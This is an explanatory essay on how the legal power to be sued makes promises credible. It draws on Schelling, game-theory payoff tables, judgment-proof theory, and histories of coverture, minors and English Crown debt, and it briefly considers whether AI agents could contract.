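# The power to be sued: how legal liability makes promises believable, for people and for AI agents

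## Schelling's point about the right to be sued

The power to be sued is the legal capacity to answer in court for a broken promise or for harm done to someone else. The economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), who shared a Nobel Prize for work on conflict and cooperation, saw that this power also has value to the party who holds it, though most people treat it as a risk to insure against. He made the point in a few lines of "An Essay on Bargaining", a 1956 article that became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

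Schelling noted that textbooks list two legal privileges of corporations: the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. He argued that the second is a privilege, even though nobody wants a lawsuit, because "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A corporation needs that power to borrow money, sign a contract, or deal with anyone it might harm.

Whether the right to be sued looks like a burden depends on timing. A bakery owner who wants a loan for a new oven wants the bank to be able to sue, because the bank would not lend if it could never collect. A year later, with the oven installed and business poor, the owner would like to be rid of the bank's claim. The claim has not changed, but the owner already has the loan it made possible. Schelling writes that the right seems a liability in retrospect but was "a prerequisite to doing business" beforehand.

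### What a lawsuit adds to a bargain

In a lawsuit, one party asks a court to decide that another party owes it something and to make the other party hand it over. For a broken contract, the court usually orders damages, a sum of money meant to leave the wronged party as well off as if the other side had kept the contract.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a sale of goods worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer, at a price of 3. Each side ends up with a value of 3 if the sale goes through and 1 if it does not. But once one side has delivered or paid, the other does best by keeping both the goods and the money. Each can see this coming, so neither goes first and the sale never happens. If the parties can sue, a buyer who refuses to pay will have to pay anyway, usually the agreed price plus some of the costs of the case, and so gains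 nothing by refusing. The seller is therefore willing to deliver because the buyer can be sued.

For a lawsuit to make a promise believable, Schelling says, some authority must be able to punish or coerce, and somebody must be able to tell whether the promise was broken. A voter who sells a vote in a secret ballot cannot make an enforceable promise, however rich the voter is, because the buyer never sees the ballot paper. Schelling adds that this also protects voters from coercion. The party making the promise must also have reachable assets, meaning wealth and income that a court can take if that party fails to perform.

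Courts also need a defendant with legal personality, the status that lets its holder own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. COHUBICOL's *Legal subject*, a glossary entry from a research project on law and computing, separates natural persons (human beings) from legal persons (all other entities with this status). It compares the status to an avatar through which its holder plays a role in law, and the holder need not be a moral person. A company, for example, has no conscience or body, but it signs contracts in its own name, and a creditor who wins a case against it collects from the company's own property.

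Many promises are made through a representative. In law, the representative is called the agent, and the person or company represented is the principal. When a purchasing manager orders steel within the authority of the job, the employer owes the money. Anyone dealing with an agent therefore wants to know who the principal is, how far the agent's authority goes, and what the principal could pay.

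### Commitment, threat and promise

Schelling treated a promise as one kind of commitment, an arrangement that changes one's own later options or incentives so that others can rely on what one will do. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, Schelling dated the idea to graduate school and to reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose. Schelling then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations in Europe and Washington. The historian Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces the 1956 essay to the foreign-aid talks and warns against reading it as nuclear strategy, which Schelling took up later. In one of the essay's examples, drawn from such talks, American officials who are free to strike the best deal they can may end up conceding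 because their partners expect them to, while officials bound by a law that Congress will not meet in time to change can hold their position.

Schelling's main example is the sale of a house worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to pay no more than $16,000 but has no way to make the seller believe that this is the limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to the buyer. The buyer would therefore refuse, and only has to show the seller the bet to be believed. Schelling points out that the seller can look for the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the buyer's commitment holds only if the third party is unwilling to deal.

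In Schelling's usage, someone who makes a threat commits to doing something if the other side does not comply, even though they would by then prefer not to. A union makes a threat when it vows a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Someone who tells a trespasser that they will call the police is giving a warning, because they would want to call anyway. The target of a threat will look for any sign that the threatener could back out, and must not be able to cancel the threat directly. Schelling therefore describes the commitment behind a threat as one made to a third party, real or fictitious.

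With a promise, the other bargainer holds the commitment. The bank can enforce the bakery's debt or forgive it, and this power to forgive doesn't weaken the bakery's promise, because the bank will use it only if it wants to. Schelling wrote that a promise is needed "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". One can tell a promise from a commitment like the house buyer's bet by checking who can release the committed party. The bet would be useless if the seller could release the buyer from it, whereas a loan still works when the lender can release the borrower.

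Some commitments are harder to classify as threats or promises. When a party stakes only its reputation with the person it is threatening, that person seems able to release it from the threat. Schelling replies that the target still cannot do so, because nobody can convincingly decide in advance to think no worse of someone who backs down. Schelling also concedes that the definition fails when an irrevocable act takes the place of a promise. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use might have to destroy its usefulness, and after that neither can release the other. Some threats also work only when combined with a promise. Relentless pursuit alone will not bring a spy out of hiding; the pursuers must also promise immunity.

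Before Schelling's essay, theorists had largely taken the power to commit for granted. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) recounts how the game theorist Reinhard Selten noticed in 1964 that the standard theory of cooperation relied on this assumption. Selten and John Harsanyi later credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much depends on whether parties can make firm commitments.

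### Bargains that fail for want of a promise

Schelling's first example of inability is a kidnapper who has lost heart and wants to let the captive go. The captive would gladly promise never to inform the police, but would have every reason to do so once free, and no court would enforce the promise. Both want the promise to be binding, but neither can make it so. Schelling suggests the grim solution that the captive confess to an act that would expose them to blackmail, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other. The captive, who would have been bound by the promise, is harmed most by the inability to make it binding.

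Unions are one example. An employer mainly wants a collective agreement, the contract a union signs on behalf of a workforce, because it promises a period without strikes. In 1947 a US Senate committee reported that if unions could break such agreements with relative impunity, "there is little reason why an employer would desire to sign such a contract". Congress responded with section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act, which allows a union to sue and be sued as an entity in federal court, a remedy that the common law had lacked. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the committee in *Textile Workers Union v. Lincoln Mills* (1957) and described the employer's promise to arbitrate grievances as the exchange for the union's promise not to strike. In that case the union sued an employer that had refused to arbitrate, and the Court held that a federal court could order the employer to do so under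 section 301.

Opponents of the bill had argued that unions would stop agreeing to no-strike clauses if they could be sued. The committee replied that Minnesota, Colorado, Wisconsin and California already had similar laws and that, as far as it could learn, such clauses had continued there about as before. This evidence is thin and comes from a committee arguing for its own bill. It also doesn't show whether employers gave anything more in return for a pledge they could enforce. Congress let employers collect money judgments only from the union's assets, not from individual members. The U.S. Supreme Court later refused to let employers claim damages from members over a broken no-strike agreement, so an employer can recover only as much money as the union itself can pay.

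British law starts from the opposite position. Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, courts must presume that a collective agreement is not a legally enforceable contract unless it is in writing and states that the parties intend it to be one. *The demise of the voluntarist exclusion zone* (Brodie, 2025) describes this as the current rule. British unions and employers still reach agreements, so something other than the threat of damages must hold many of them together. Schelling allowed for this. Parties who expect to bargain again have a reason to keep their word, and knowing that others will remember a breach can deter it as a court would. A union that does want its no-strike pledge to be legally binding can have the agreement say so, an option the captive did not have.

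The contractor in Schelling's list cannot make his promise believable by accepting liability, because he has no assets to pay damages if he loses a suit and the law will not imprison debtors. Suppose he is a roofer with $5,000 to his name, and a botched job could do $50,000 of harm to the house. He can sign a contract accepting full responsibility, and the customer can sue and win, but the customer will collect $5,000 and bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call a person judgment-proof when he has too few reachable assets to pay what a court would award. Schelling's example depends on the law as well as the contractor's poverty, because where creditors could have debtors jailed, even a poor man had something to lose, and so something to pledge.

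Closing the debtors' prison is a liability cap, meaning any rule that stops a creditor from collecting more than a certain amount, or in a certain form. Schelling did not use the term and did not argue for bringing debtors' prisons back, but his example shows the effect of a cap. By protecting the roofer after things go wrong, the rule takes away part of what he could have offered beforehand. Schelling says only that the parties may be unable to strike "at least the same bargain", so the roofer may still get work. But the customer might offer a smaller job, hold back payment until the roof has survived a winter, or insist on a lower price. An honest roofer who intends to make good any damage gets these worse terms too, because he cannot show that he is different from other roofers.

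People differ in how much they can promise. Schelling imagined a society in which only some people belong to a cult whose oath, "cross my heart", is absolutely binding, and everyone knows who the members are. A member who swears to pay no more than $16,000 for a house has made a final offer, while a seller outside the cult who asks for $19,000 is only haggling. In this negotiation, the member gains what the outsider loses. But when someone lacks the power to make a promise that both sides want, both lose, as with the kidnapper who wanted to release the captive and the customer who wanted a roof.

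A similar inequality could now arise between people and AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as buying, negotiating or contracting with little step-by-step human direction. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) discusses systems that directly carry out tasks for a user. This makes the user roughly a principal in law, though the paper finds that the technical idea of an agent matches only part of the legal one. The system itself has no legal personality. Salib and Goldstein point out that, by default, an AI cannot make an enforceable contract, the other party can refuse to perform without penalty, and the owner can take whatever the AI earns. Of the two, only people can formally be sued. In practice, however, a person's limited assets and legal protections restrict what a creditor can recover, while an AI agent may have the backing of a wealthy company or run on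 software that the other party can check before dealing with it. If liability is an asset, it is therefore an open question whether people or AI agents have more of it.

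## How liability makes a promise believable

The sale that Salib and Goldstein describe, of goods worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer at a price of 3, is their "goods game". In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the buyer's payoff and the second is the seller's. Without an enforceable contract, the payoffs are:

| | Seller does not deliver | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not pay | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
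| Buyer pays | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 5 by refusing to pay and 3 by paying. If the seller does not deliver, the buyer gets 1 by refusing and 0 by paying. So the buyer does better to refuse whatever the seller does, and the seller does better to keep the goods whatever the buyer does. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone, is no delivery and no payment. (The payoffs are stylised. Counting strictly from the price and the two valuations would give slightly different figures where one side cheats, but the result depends only on their order.)

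An enforceable contract changes the two cells in which one side cheats:

| | Seller does not deliver | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not pay | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

A buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay now loses in court and ends up with 2 instead of 5. Paying is better for the buyer whether the seller delivers (3 instead of 2) or not (2 instead of 1), and delivering is better for the seller. The only equilibrium is the completed sale, and the combined payoff rises from 2 to 6.

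The court has cut the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2 and raised the victim's from 0 to 2. Suppose it fined the cheat but kept the money, so that the victim still got 0. A seller who trusted the buyer would deliver, but a seller with doubts would not, because delivering to a cheat would bring 0 and holding back would bring at least 1. Both trade and no trade would then be equilibria. The fine alone would be enough only if one side moved first and the other responded. A seller who delivered first could expect payment, because the buyer would get 3 for paying and 2 for cheating.

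Some sales need no court because the parties can swap goods and money on the spot. Salib and Goldstein note that relying only on such swaps severely limits the deals people can make. They could still buy bread from a bakery, but they couldn't borrow money or insure a house.

### How much a promiser must stand to lose

The second table assumes a court that catches every breach and a loser who can always pay. Without those assumptions, a promise is believable when

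p × min(D, W) + R ≥ g

where:

- p is the chance that the other side succeeds in enforcing the promise;
- D is the damages a court would award;
- W is the promiser's reachable assets;
- R is whatever else the promiser would lose by breaking the promise, such as reputation;
- g is what the promiser would gain by breaking it.

The left side is the promiser's expected loss from a breach. It uses min(D, W), the smaller of D and W, because a court cannot collect more than it awards (D) or more than the promiser has (W).

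Suppose a contractor could gain $40,000 by walking away from a half-finished job. A court would award the customer $100,000, the customer has a 0.8 chance of enforcing the claim, and the contractor has no reputation to lose. If the contractor has $30,000 in reachable assets, the expected loss from walking away is 0.8 × $30,000 = $24,000, which is less than the gain. With $60,000, the expected loss rises to $48,000, and the contractor does better by finishing the job. Finishing is the better choice once reachable assets exceed $40,000 ÷ 0.8 = $50,000. Assets above $100,000 don't increase the expected loss, because the court will not award more than that.

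Reputation lowers the threshold. If walking away would also cost the contractor $16,000 in future business, the assets only have to offset the remaining $24,000 gain from walking away, and the threshold falls to $30,000. But the customer has to be able to judge these numbers in advance. Money that the contractor can hide or spend before the case ends does little to make the promise believable.

A low chance of enforcement is a different problem from a lack of assets, and it needs a different remedy. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the terms "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof", which scholars had used as synonyms. If the chance of enforcement in the contractor's case were only 0.3, even a billionaire would expect to lose just $30,000 by walking away. Raising the damages to $150,000 would solve that by increasing the expected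 loss to $45,000 (0.3 × $150,000), but it would not deter a contractor who has only $30,000 to lose.

Sometimes the chance of enforcement is zero. Salib and Goldstein, who want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, concede that humans and AIs could not usefully sign a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

Laboratory experiments partly test this condition. In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) set up small labour markets, using mostly students in Zurich, in which employers offered wages and workers then chose how hard to work. In one version, employers did not have to pay what they had promised, and new identity numbers each round kept anyone from building a reputation. With p and R both at about zero, the condition predicts broken promises. Employers' offers rose over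 the rounds while their payments fell. Employers kept their wage promises in 13% of deals in sessions where the researchers had first shown them an example of reliable workers, and in 11% where the example showed unreliable workers.

When the researchers made the wage promise binding, average pay roughly tripled in the first group of sessions, from 11.6 to 33.9 points, and doubled in the second, from 8.5 to 16.5. Workers believed employers who could bind themselves on wages, but they were still free to do as little as they liked, so the binding promise gave employers no reason to believe them. In the optimistic sessions, average effort on a scale from 1 to 9 was 3.7 with binding wages and 2.6 without them, though this advantage faded over time. In the pessimistic sessions, effort did not rise at all. When employers could also recognise workers from earlier rounds, effort was higher in both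 groups, by about 1 point in the pessimistic sessions and 1.8 points in the optimistic ones.

An older experiment found more honesty than the condition predicts. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, had 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard play a game in which one player decides whether to enter a deal and a second player then keeps or breaks it. Keeping the deal gave each player $1.50. If the second player broke it, a random draw determined whether they were liable. They got $1.20 if they were and $2.50 if they were not. Breaking the deal without being held liable therefore gained them $1.00 over keeping it, and liability took away $1.30, so a purely self-interested player should keep the deal only if the chance of liability is at least 1.00 ÷ 1.30, or about 0.77.

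At a chance of 0.9, second players kept 36 of 42 deals, much as predicted. At 0.1, the prediction was that they would all cheat, but among strangers paired afresh each round, the share of deals kept rose from 41% to 77% over six rounds. Bohnet and colleagues explain this by the caution of the first players. When the law offers little protection, people deal only with those they trust, so honesty is rewarded. But the players saw only how the whole group had behaved in the previous round, so they could not single out honest partners. First players still turned down about half of the possible deals, and the stakes were only about a dollar. A fair reading is that R includes a person's own reluctance to cheat, which can be large compared with a small temptation but is hard for a stranger to see.

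In one session, the same eight pairs played together throughout. All eight deals went well in the second-to-last round, but nobody entered a deal in the last round. Players no longer had a reason to protect the relationship, so they stopped trusting each other.

### A reason to perform and compensation for failure

The $50,000 threshold concerns a contractor who is deciding whether to cheat. But a contractor who wants to finish the job may still fail, for example because a fire destroys the materials. The customer then cares about how much the contractor can pay.

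Suppose honest failures happen in 5% of jobs, the contractor is liable for them, and the customer's loss is the full $100,000. From a contractor with $60,000, the customer collects $48,000 on average after allowing for the 0.8 chance of enforcement, which leaves $52,000 uncovered. Spread over all jobs, that is an expected loss of $2,600 a job. From a contractor with $100,000 or more, the customer collects $80,000 on average, and the expected loss is $1,000 a job. (The threshold for honesty also rises slightly, to about $52,600, because an honest contractor will sometimes have to pay damages anyway.)

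The customer can therefore rely on the contractor with $60,000 to try to finish the job, but not to cover the whole loss if it fails. A promiser can compensate the customer fully only if its assets cover the whole loss and the courts work well. A customer who cares only about the average outcome would accept the less wealthy contractor if the price were $1,600 lower. Other customers may prefer to buy insurance, or ask for a bond or a guarantor.

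The amount the promiser loses can also differ from the amount the victim receives. Jail hurts a debtor but pays the creditor nothing. Someone has to pay the legal costs, but that money doesn't go to the person who won. Bartling and colleagues cite 2008 estimates that lenders who must use the legal system to collect from unwilling borrowers recover an average of 57 cents on the dollar in Germany and about 45 cents in Italy. These estimates don't measure how much the borrowers lose.

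Liability can also offer compensation without giving anyone a reason to perform. When Bohnet and colleagues set the chance of liability at 0.5, a second player could expect $1.85 from breaking the deal and only $1.50 from keeping it. A first player who expected a breach could still expect $0.85 from entering, against $0.50 from staying out, because the court would often make good the loss. In the first three rounds between strangers, first players entered 78 of 84 possible deals, and second players broke 53 of those 78. Most first players were willing to deal because of the chance of compensation, not because they relied on the promise.

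A bargain rarely needs unlimited liability to deter cheating or to compensate the other side. The promiser has a reason to perform once the expected loss from cheating reaches the gain, and the other side needs no more compensation than its own loss. A penalty above that loss can even make a contract worse. Suppose a joiner agrees to build a shop a counter for $1,500. The counter is worth $2,000 to the shop, but the price of timber jumps and the job would now cost the joiner $6,000. If the joiner can withdraw by paying $500 before the shop has paid anything, the shop gets the same gain it expected from the counter and the joiner loses $500. Under a $50,000 penalty, the joiner would build the counter at a loss of $4,500, and a sensible joiner would have charged more at the start to cover that risk.

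In some cases, though, a promiser's wealth may matter well beyond the size of an ordinary contract. If the customer in the earlier example had only a 1% chance of proving a breach, deterring a $40,000 temptation would take $4 million in damages and a contractor able to pay them. Some activities can also do so much harm that nobody can set a realistic upper limit on it.

### When possible harm exceeds wealth

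The economic theory of people who cannot pay for the harm they cause comes largely from accident law. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, since they lose everything in both cases. In Shavell's model, a person chooses how much care to take, and more care makes an accident less likely. The efficient level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. A person with few assets minimises the cost of care plus the expected payment, which is smaller than the expected harm, and so takes too little care.

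The effect depends on the rule of liability. Under strict liability, people who cause harm must pay for it however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. The roofer who could do $50,000 of harm to a house makes a convenient example. Suppose that extra checking would cut the chance of this harm from 20% to 10%, and that the roofer values the time and trouble at $4,000. The checking is worth doing, because it reduces the expected harm by $5,000. Whether he does it depends on how much it reduces his expected payment:

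| Roofer's assets | Saving from care under strict liability | Saving from care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $500: no extra care | $1,000: no extra care |
| $25,000 | $2,500: no extra care | $5,000: extra care |
| $45,000 | $4,500: extra care | $9,000: extra care |

Under strict liability, care only makes a payment less likely, so the roofer needs $40,000 in assets before checking is worthwhile for him. Under negligence, a careful roofer owes nothing, so $20,000 is enough. Shavell proves this in general. Under strict liability, people with very few assets take no care, and above that point care rises with assets. Under negligence, people with few assets take the same care as they would under strict liability, but they switch to the efficient level once their assets reach some amount that is still less than the full harm.

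The comparison assumes that care takes effort, not money. If the roofer has to buy safety equipment, he spends money that a court could otherwise have taken from him, which makes care cheaper for him. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, mentions the theoretical possibility that a person with few assets would then take too much care. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, also treats the difference between the two rules as depending on whether care costs money.

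People who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause also take on too many risky activities. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 is considering an activity that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to pay only $1,000, and so may go ahead even if the benefit to them is only $5,000.

Insurance is only a partial solution, because people with few assets have less reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses the victim would otherwise have borne. The law can make insurance compulsory, as many places do for drivers. This protects victims better, but its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe precautions and set the premium to match. If it can, the insured person takes efficient care. If it cannot, a fully insured person in Shavell's model takes no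 care at all, and would have been more careful with only their own $30,000 at stake.

Another remedy is to require people to have a minimum amount of assets before they take part in an activity. Shavell found that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm, even in a model where the state can observe everyone's wealth. People whose assets fall just short of the harm already have nearly the right incentives, so admitting them does very little damage, and some of them would gain a lot from taking part. In an example from the 1986 article, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but accidents are so unlikely that the expected loss is about $100,000. Requiring every owner to have $2 million would shut out some who could easily afford the expected loss and might run the plant with reasonable care.

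Shavell's results do not carry over directly to promises, because accident victims usually cannot choose who might injure them. A pedestrian cannot check a driver's bank balance before crossing the road, and bears the loss if the driver cannot pay. But a customer can ask about the roofer's assets before signing, and can refuse the deal or offer less if the roofer has too few. The roofer therefore bears much of the cost of having few assets, through lost work or lower prices.

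### Making a deal possible and getting a good price

In the goods game, any price between 1 and 6 leaves both sides better off than no sale. If the buyer can be sued, a promise to pay either 3 or 5 becomes believable. The power to be sued therefore makes the sale possible but doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gain. A buyer who wants to hold the price at 3 needs another kind of commitment, such as the bet the seller could not cancel in Schelling's house sale.

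The power to be sued can even leave a buyer with a worse price. Suppose a buyer has only 2 in cash and wants the same goods, which the seller values at 1. If nobody can enforce a promise to pay later, the buyer can pay 2 on the spot, and the seller has reason to accept. If the buyer can make a binding promise to pay later, the seller may hold out for 5, although the sale was possible without that promise.

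How much a buyer gains from the power to be sued also depends on whether rival buyers have it. Suppose two buyers both value the goods at 6 and need a month to pay. If only the first can be sued, the seller has no reason to accept the second's offer, however high, and the first may get the goods for little more than 1. If both can be sued, they can bid against each other until the price approaches 6. The first buyer needs the power to be sued in both cases, but gets a better price from it only while the rival lacks it.

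Greater liability can still earn a better price when it covers more of the other side's loss. The contractor who has $60,000 and one who has $600,000 both have enough at stake to make their promises believable, but the wealthier one offers fuller compensation for an honest failure. That extra compensation is worth $1,600 a job to a customer who cares only about the average outcome, and more to one who could not easily absorb the loss. Because the court will not award more than $100,000, the wealthier contractor's other $500,000 adds nothing to what they can charge for this job.

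## People and states that could not be sued

If Schelling is right, a party that nobody can sue should miss bargains that others get. Married women, minors and governments have been in that position, so their history can be used to test this. But a party that is hard to sue may also have little worth taking. In the condition for a believable promise, immunity reduces p, the chance of enforcement, to zero, while poverty reduces W, the reachable assets. A seller may refuse credit in either case, so a refusal supports Schelling directly only if the buyer could have paid.

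### Married women under coverture

Coverture was the English common-law doctrine that husband and wife were one person. *Favoured or oppressed* (Bailey, 2002) explains that a wife could not make contracts in her own right, and that her husband took ownership of all her movable goods. He also managed her land and kept the rents, though he needed her consent to sell it. Story's *A Treatise On The Law Of Contracts* adds that a creditor could not sue either spouse on a contract the wife had made unless the husband approved it.

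A wife who wanted to rent a workshop or buy stock on credit therefore could not offer property or the right to sue her if she failed to pay. Eighteenth-century legal guides counted this immunity among her privileges, since a creditor who could not sue her could not have her jailed for debt.

Families still had to eat, and most buying involved credit, so the law let a wife buy necessaries in her husband's name. Necessaries were food, clothing, lodging and medicine that suited his rank and wealth. She acted as his agent, and the law presumed his consent from the fact that they lived together. A shopkeeper could therefore serve her without asking him, and sue him if the bill went unpaid.

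This left the trader with two risks. A court might not consider the goods necessary. Bailey describes a clergyman who did not have to pay for his estranged wife's millinery because the judge thought it mere trappings. The husband might also have withdrawn his credit. In thirteen newspapers, sampled every fifth year, Bailey found 278 notices in which husbands refused to pay their wives' debts. The wife had left in 157 of them and the couple had agreed to separate in 34, but 68 mentioned no separation.

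A wife who ran away lost the right to use her husband's credit, but creditors still could not sue her. When someone objected that a wife who had eloped with a lover would starve, the judge William de Grey replied that the difficulty of getting credit would keep women to their duty. He thus accepted that people who cannot be sued find it hard to get credit, and he approved of the result.

Practice was often looser than the doctrine. Bailey cites the historian Margot Finn's work on local small-debt courts, which shows that creditors frequently treated wives as though they could contract for necessaries in their own names. *Minding Their Own Business* (2015) reconstructs the dealings of Elizabeth Carter and Elizabeth Hatchett, two married women who ran a pawnbroking business together in early eighteenth-century London. Pawnbrokers depend on the courts less than most lenders do, because they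 already hold the borrower's goods.

Some English towns had a more direct remedy for wives who traded on their own account. A wife could register as a *feme sole*, a "single woman", and do business as if she were unmarried. Pearlston (2007) notes that these women held their trade assets separately from their husbands' property and had to be able to make enforceable contracts, which meant being able to sue and be sued. According to Legal History Miscellany's *Femme sole status a failed feminist dream* (2019), London's book of customs shows that the custom was mainly meant to protect the husband's business.

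Some American colonies passed laws with a similar effect. Lawmakers had been reluctant to let wives make contracts because a wife who became liable to others might be unable to give her husband the services he had first claim to, according to a history page from California State University, Long Beach. The treatise chapter *Married Women* records that South Carolina recognised London's custom only for shopkeeping.

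Parliament later changed the rule for wives in general. Section 12 of the Married Women's Property Act 1870, quoted in *Parties To Contracts Infants Married Women*, ended a husband's liability for debts his wife had contracted before the marriage. Her creditors could instead sue her and collect from property she held for her separate use. The Married Women's Property Act 1882 let a wife make contracts, sue and be sued on her own, but only to the extent of her separate property.

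Coverture is therefore an imperfect test of Schelling's point. Most wives lacked both property and the power to be sued, and the reforms gave them both at once, so we cannot tell how much of their difficulty came from immunity from suit alone. The *feme sole* custom comes closest to supporting him, because towns that wanted wives to trade had to let creditors sue them. But even these wives had trade assets of their own that creditors could take.

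### Minors and the price of a winter coat

Even a wealthy minor may be unable to make a binding promise, because the law lets minors undo most of their contracts. Parsons explains in *The Law Of Contracts* that their immature judgment would otherwise expose them to harm.

Suppose a seventeen-year-old who has inherited a prosperous farm wants a winter coat on credit. If the law let him keep the coat and refuse to pay, a tailor would have no reason to trust him, even though the farm is worth many times the price of the coat. Wharton writes in *A Commentary On The Law Of Contracts* that a minor might have "an estate fully adequate to his support", yet sellers might refuse to supply him or demand exorbitant terms because they could not collect from the estate. Rich minors are the clearest support for Schelling in this section, because the obstacle to their getting credit is legal immunity rather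 than poverty.

The law remedies this by making minors pay for necessaries. Parsons adds that they owe the fair worth of the goods, not the agreed price. If the young farmer agrees to pay £35 for a coat worth £20, the tailor can recover £20. The rule makes the farmer liable enough to get a coat, while stopping the tailor from exploiting his inexperience. But the tailor also can't charge extra for the risk of a lawsuit, so a cautious tailor may still ask for cash.

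In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a tailor who had sold a Cambridge undergraduate clothes, including eleven fancy waistcoats, lost his claim because the student already had enough to wear. Ireland's Law Reform Commission quotes a commentator who pointed out that year that the judges had not explained how a seller could find out what the buyer already owned. The commentator expected that "prudent tradesmen will deal with infants only for cash", and thought this might be desirable.

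The law may therefore intend minors to lose some bargains. A student who has to pay cash will buy fewer waistcoats. But the evidence that minors lose bargains comes from lawyers' reasoning about how sellers would behave, and none of these writers counted refused sales or compared prices.

### A king who could not be made to pay

The English Crown's immunity began with the rule that nobody could sue a lord in the lord's own court. Getzler (2025), in *Monstrans de droit, Petition of Right, and Liability for Crown Debt*, quotes a legal treatise of about 1230 on what people could do if the king wrongly took their property. They could petition him to correct the act, but if he refused, they had to leave his punishment to God. Under a later procedure called the petition of right, the king was expected to let a claim go ahead if it would have been valid against an ordinary subject. But a creditor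 who won still could not send bailiffs to seize Crown property, or threaten the king with bankruptcy or debtors' prison.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how the early Stuart kings treated their lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year ended he paid the interest, refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders waited until 1628 for their money. The Crown obtained most of its loans by threatening lenders, and by the 1630s it could not borrow from London or abroad.

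The Crown was short of money as well as immune from suit. In 1617 it spent £486,000 against revenue of £450,000, and it was selling its lands to cover such gaps. Parliament could have granted more taxes, but it wanted limits on royal power in return, which the Stuarts refused. Lenders therefore had reason to doubt that the king could repay them or that anyone could make him.

For a time, Charles II was able to borrow from London's goldsmith bankers by pledging future tax revenue. The bankers took deposits from savers at 6%, the legal maximum, and bought Crown orders at a discount that implied a return of 10% to 30%, according to Palgrave's *Exploring Economic History*. In 1672, short of money in a war against the Dutch, the king suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt. This was the Stop of the Exchequer, which the introduction to the Calendar of Treasury Books on British History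 Online calls "the first acknowledged bankruptcy in English History". The suspension was supposed to last a year, but the king extended it indefinitely and paid very little interest.

The same introduction shows that the Exchequer kept repaying private individuals who were not bankers. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, notes that the Stop also spared loans that Parliament had authorised. Lenders could remember this when they later decided whose promise to trust.

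The bankers went to court in 1690, two years after the Glorious Revolution, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Most of the judges agreed that the bankers had a valid claim to the pledged taxes, but they disagreed about whether a court could order the Treasury to pay. Lord Keeper Somers held that the Lord Treasurer could always withhold payment for reasons of state. The House of Lords rejected that view in 1699, but the House of Commons still had to vote the money, and it delayed doing so. An act of 1701 finally gave the bankers 3% interest instead of the promised 6%, with no return of their capital.

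The bankers had therefore gained little by winning in court. Getzler concludes that a creditor could always fail to collect from the Crown, however clear the claim.

### Why lenders trusted the government after 1688

North and Weingast argue that a ruler can make promises believable by building a reputation or by accepting constraints. They think reputation often fails in wartime, because a king whose survival is at stake cares little about whether he can borrow in ten years. In the earlier condition, this means that R falls as the temptation to default grows.

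After 1688 the Crown was much more constrained. It needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and Parliament represented many of the people with money to lend. The king also could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him, as James I had done with Chief Justice Coke. North and Weingast write that independent courts greatly expanded the government's ability "to bond itself".

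New financial arrangements added to these constraints. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. From 1694 the Bank of England managed the government's loans, and it could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government stopped paying interest on its earlier debt, the Bank would have to stop its own payments, so the government would have trouble drawing on a new loan.

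North and Weingast report that the amount the government could borrow and the interest rate it paid changed rapidly. The interest rates below are for selected long-term loans, some made a year or two away from the date of the debt figure.

| Date of debt figure | Government debt | Interest on a long-term loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | no long-term loans |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 14% (1693) |
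| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% (1697) |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |

The government's debt rose from 2% or 3% of national income in 1688 to about 40% by 1697. North and Weingast take its ability to borrow so much more at lower rates as a sign that lending to it had become less risky.

Other historians doubt that the Revolution caused the fall in rates. Sussman and Yafeh's *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) finds that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688 and moved together with Dutch rates. British rates were also no lower than those of European countries that protected property rights less well. Sussman's *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* finds that the rates London's city government paid on its borrowing fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century,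 in a pattern similar to the rest of Europe. Some of the fall in the cost of government debt may therefore have come from financial changes that had little to do with the English constitution.

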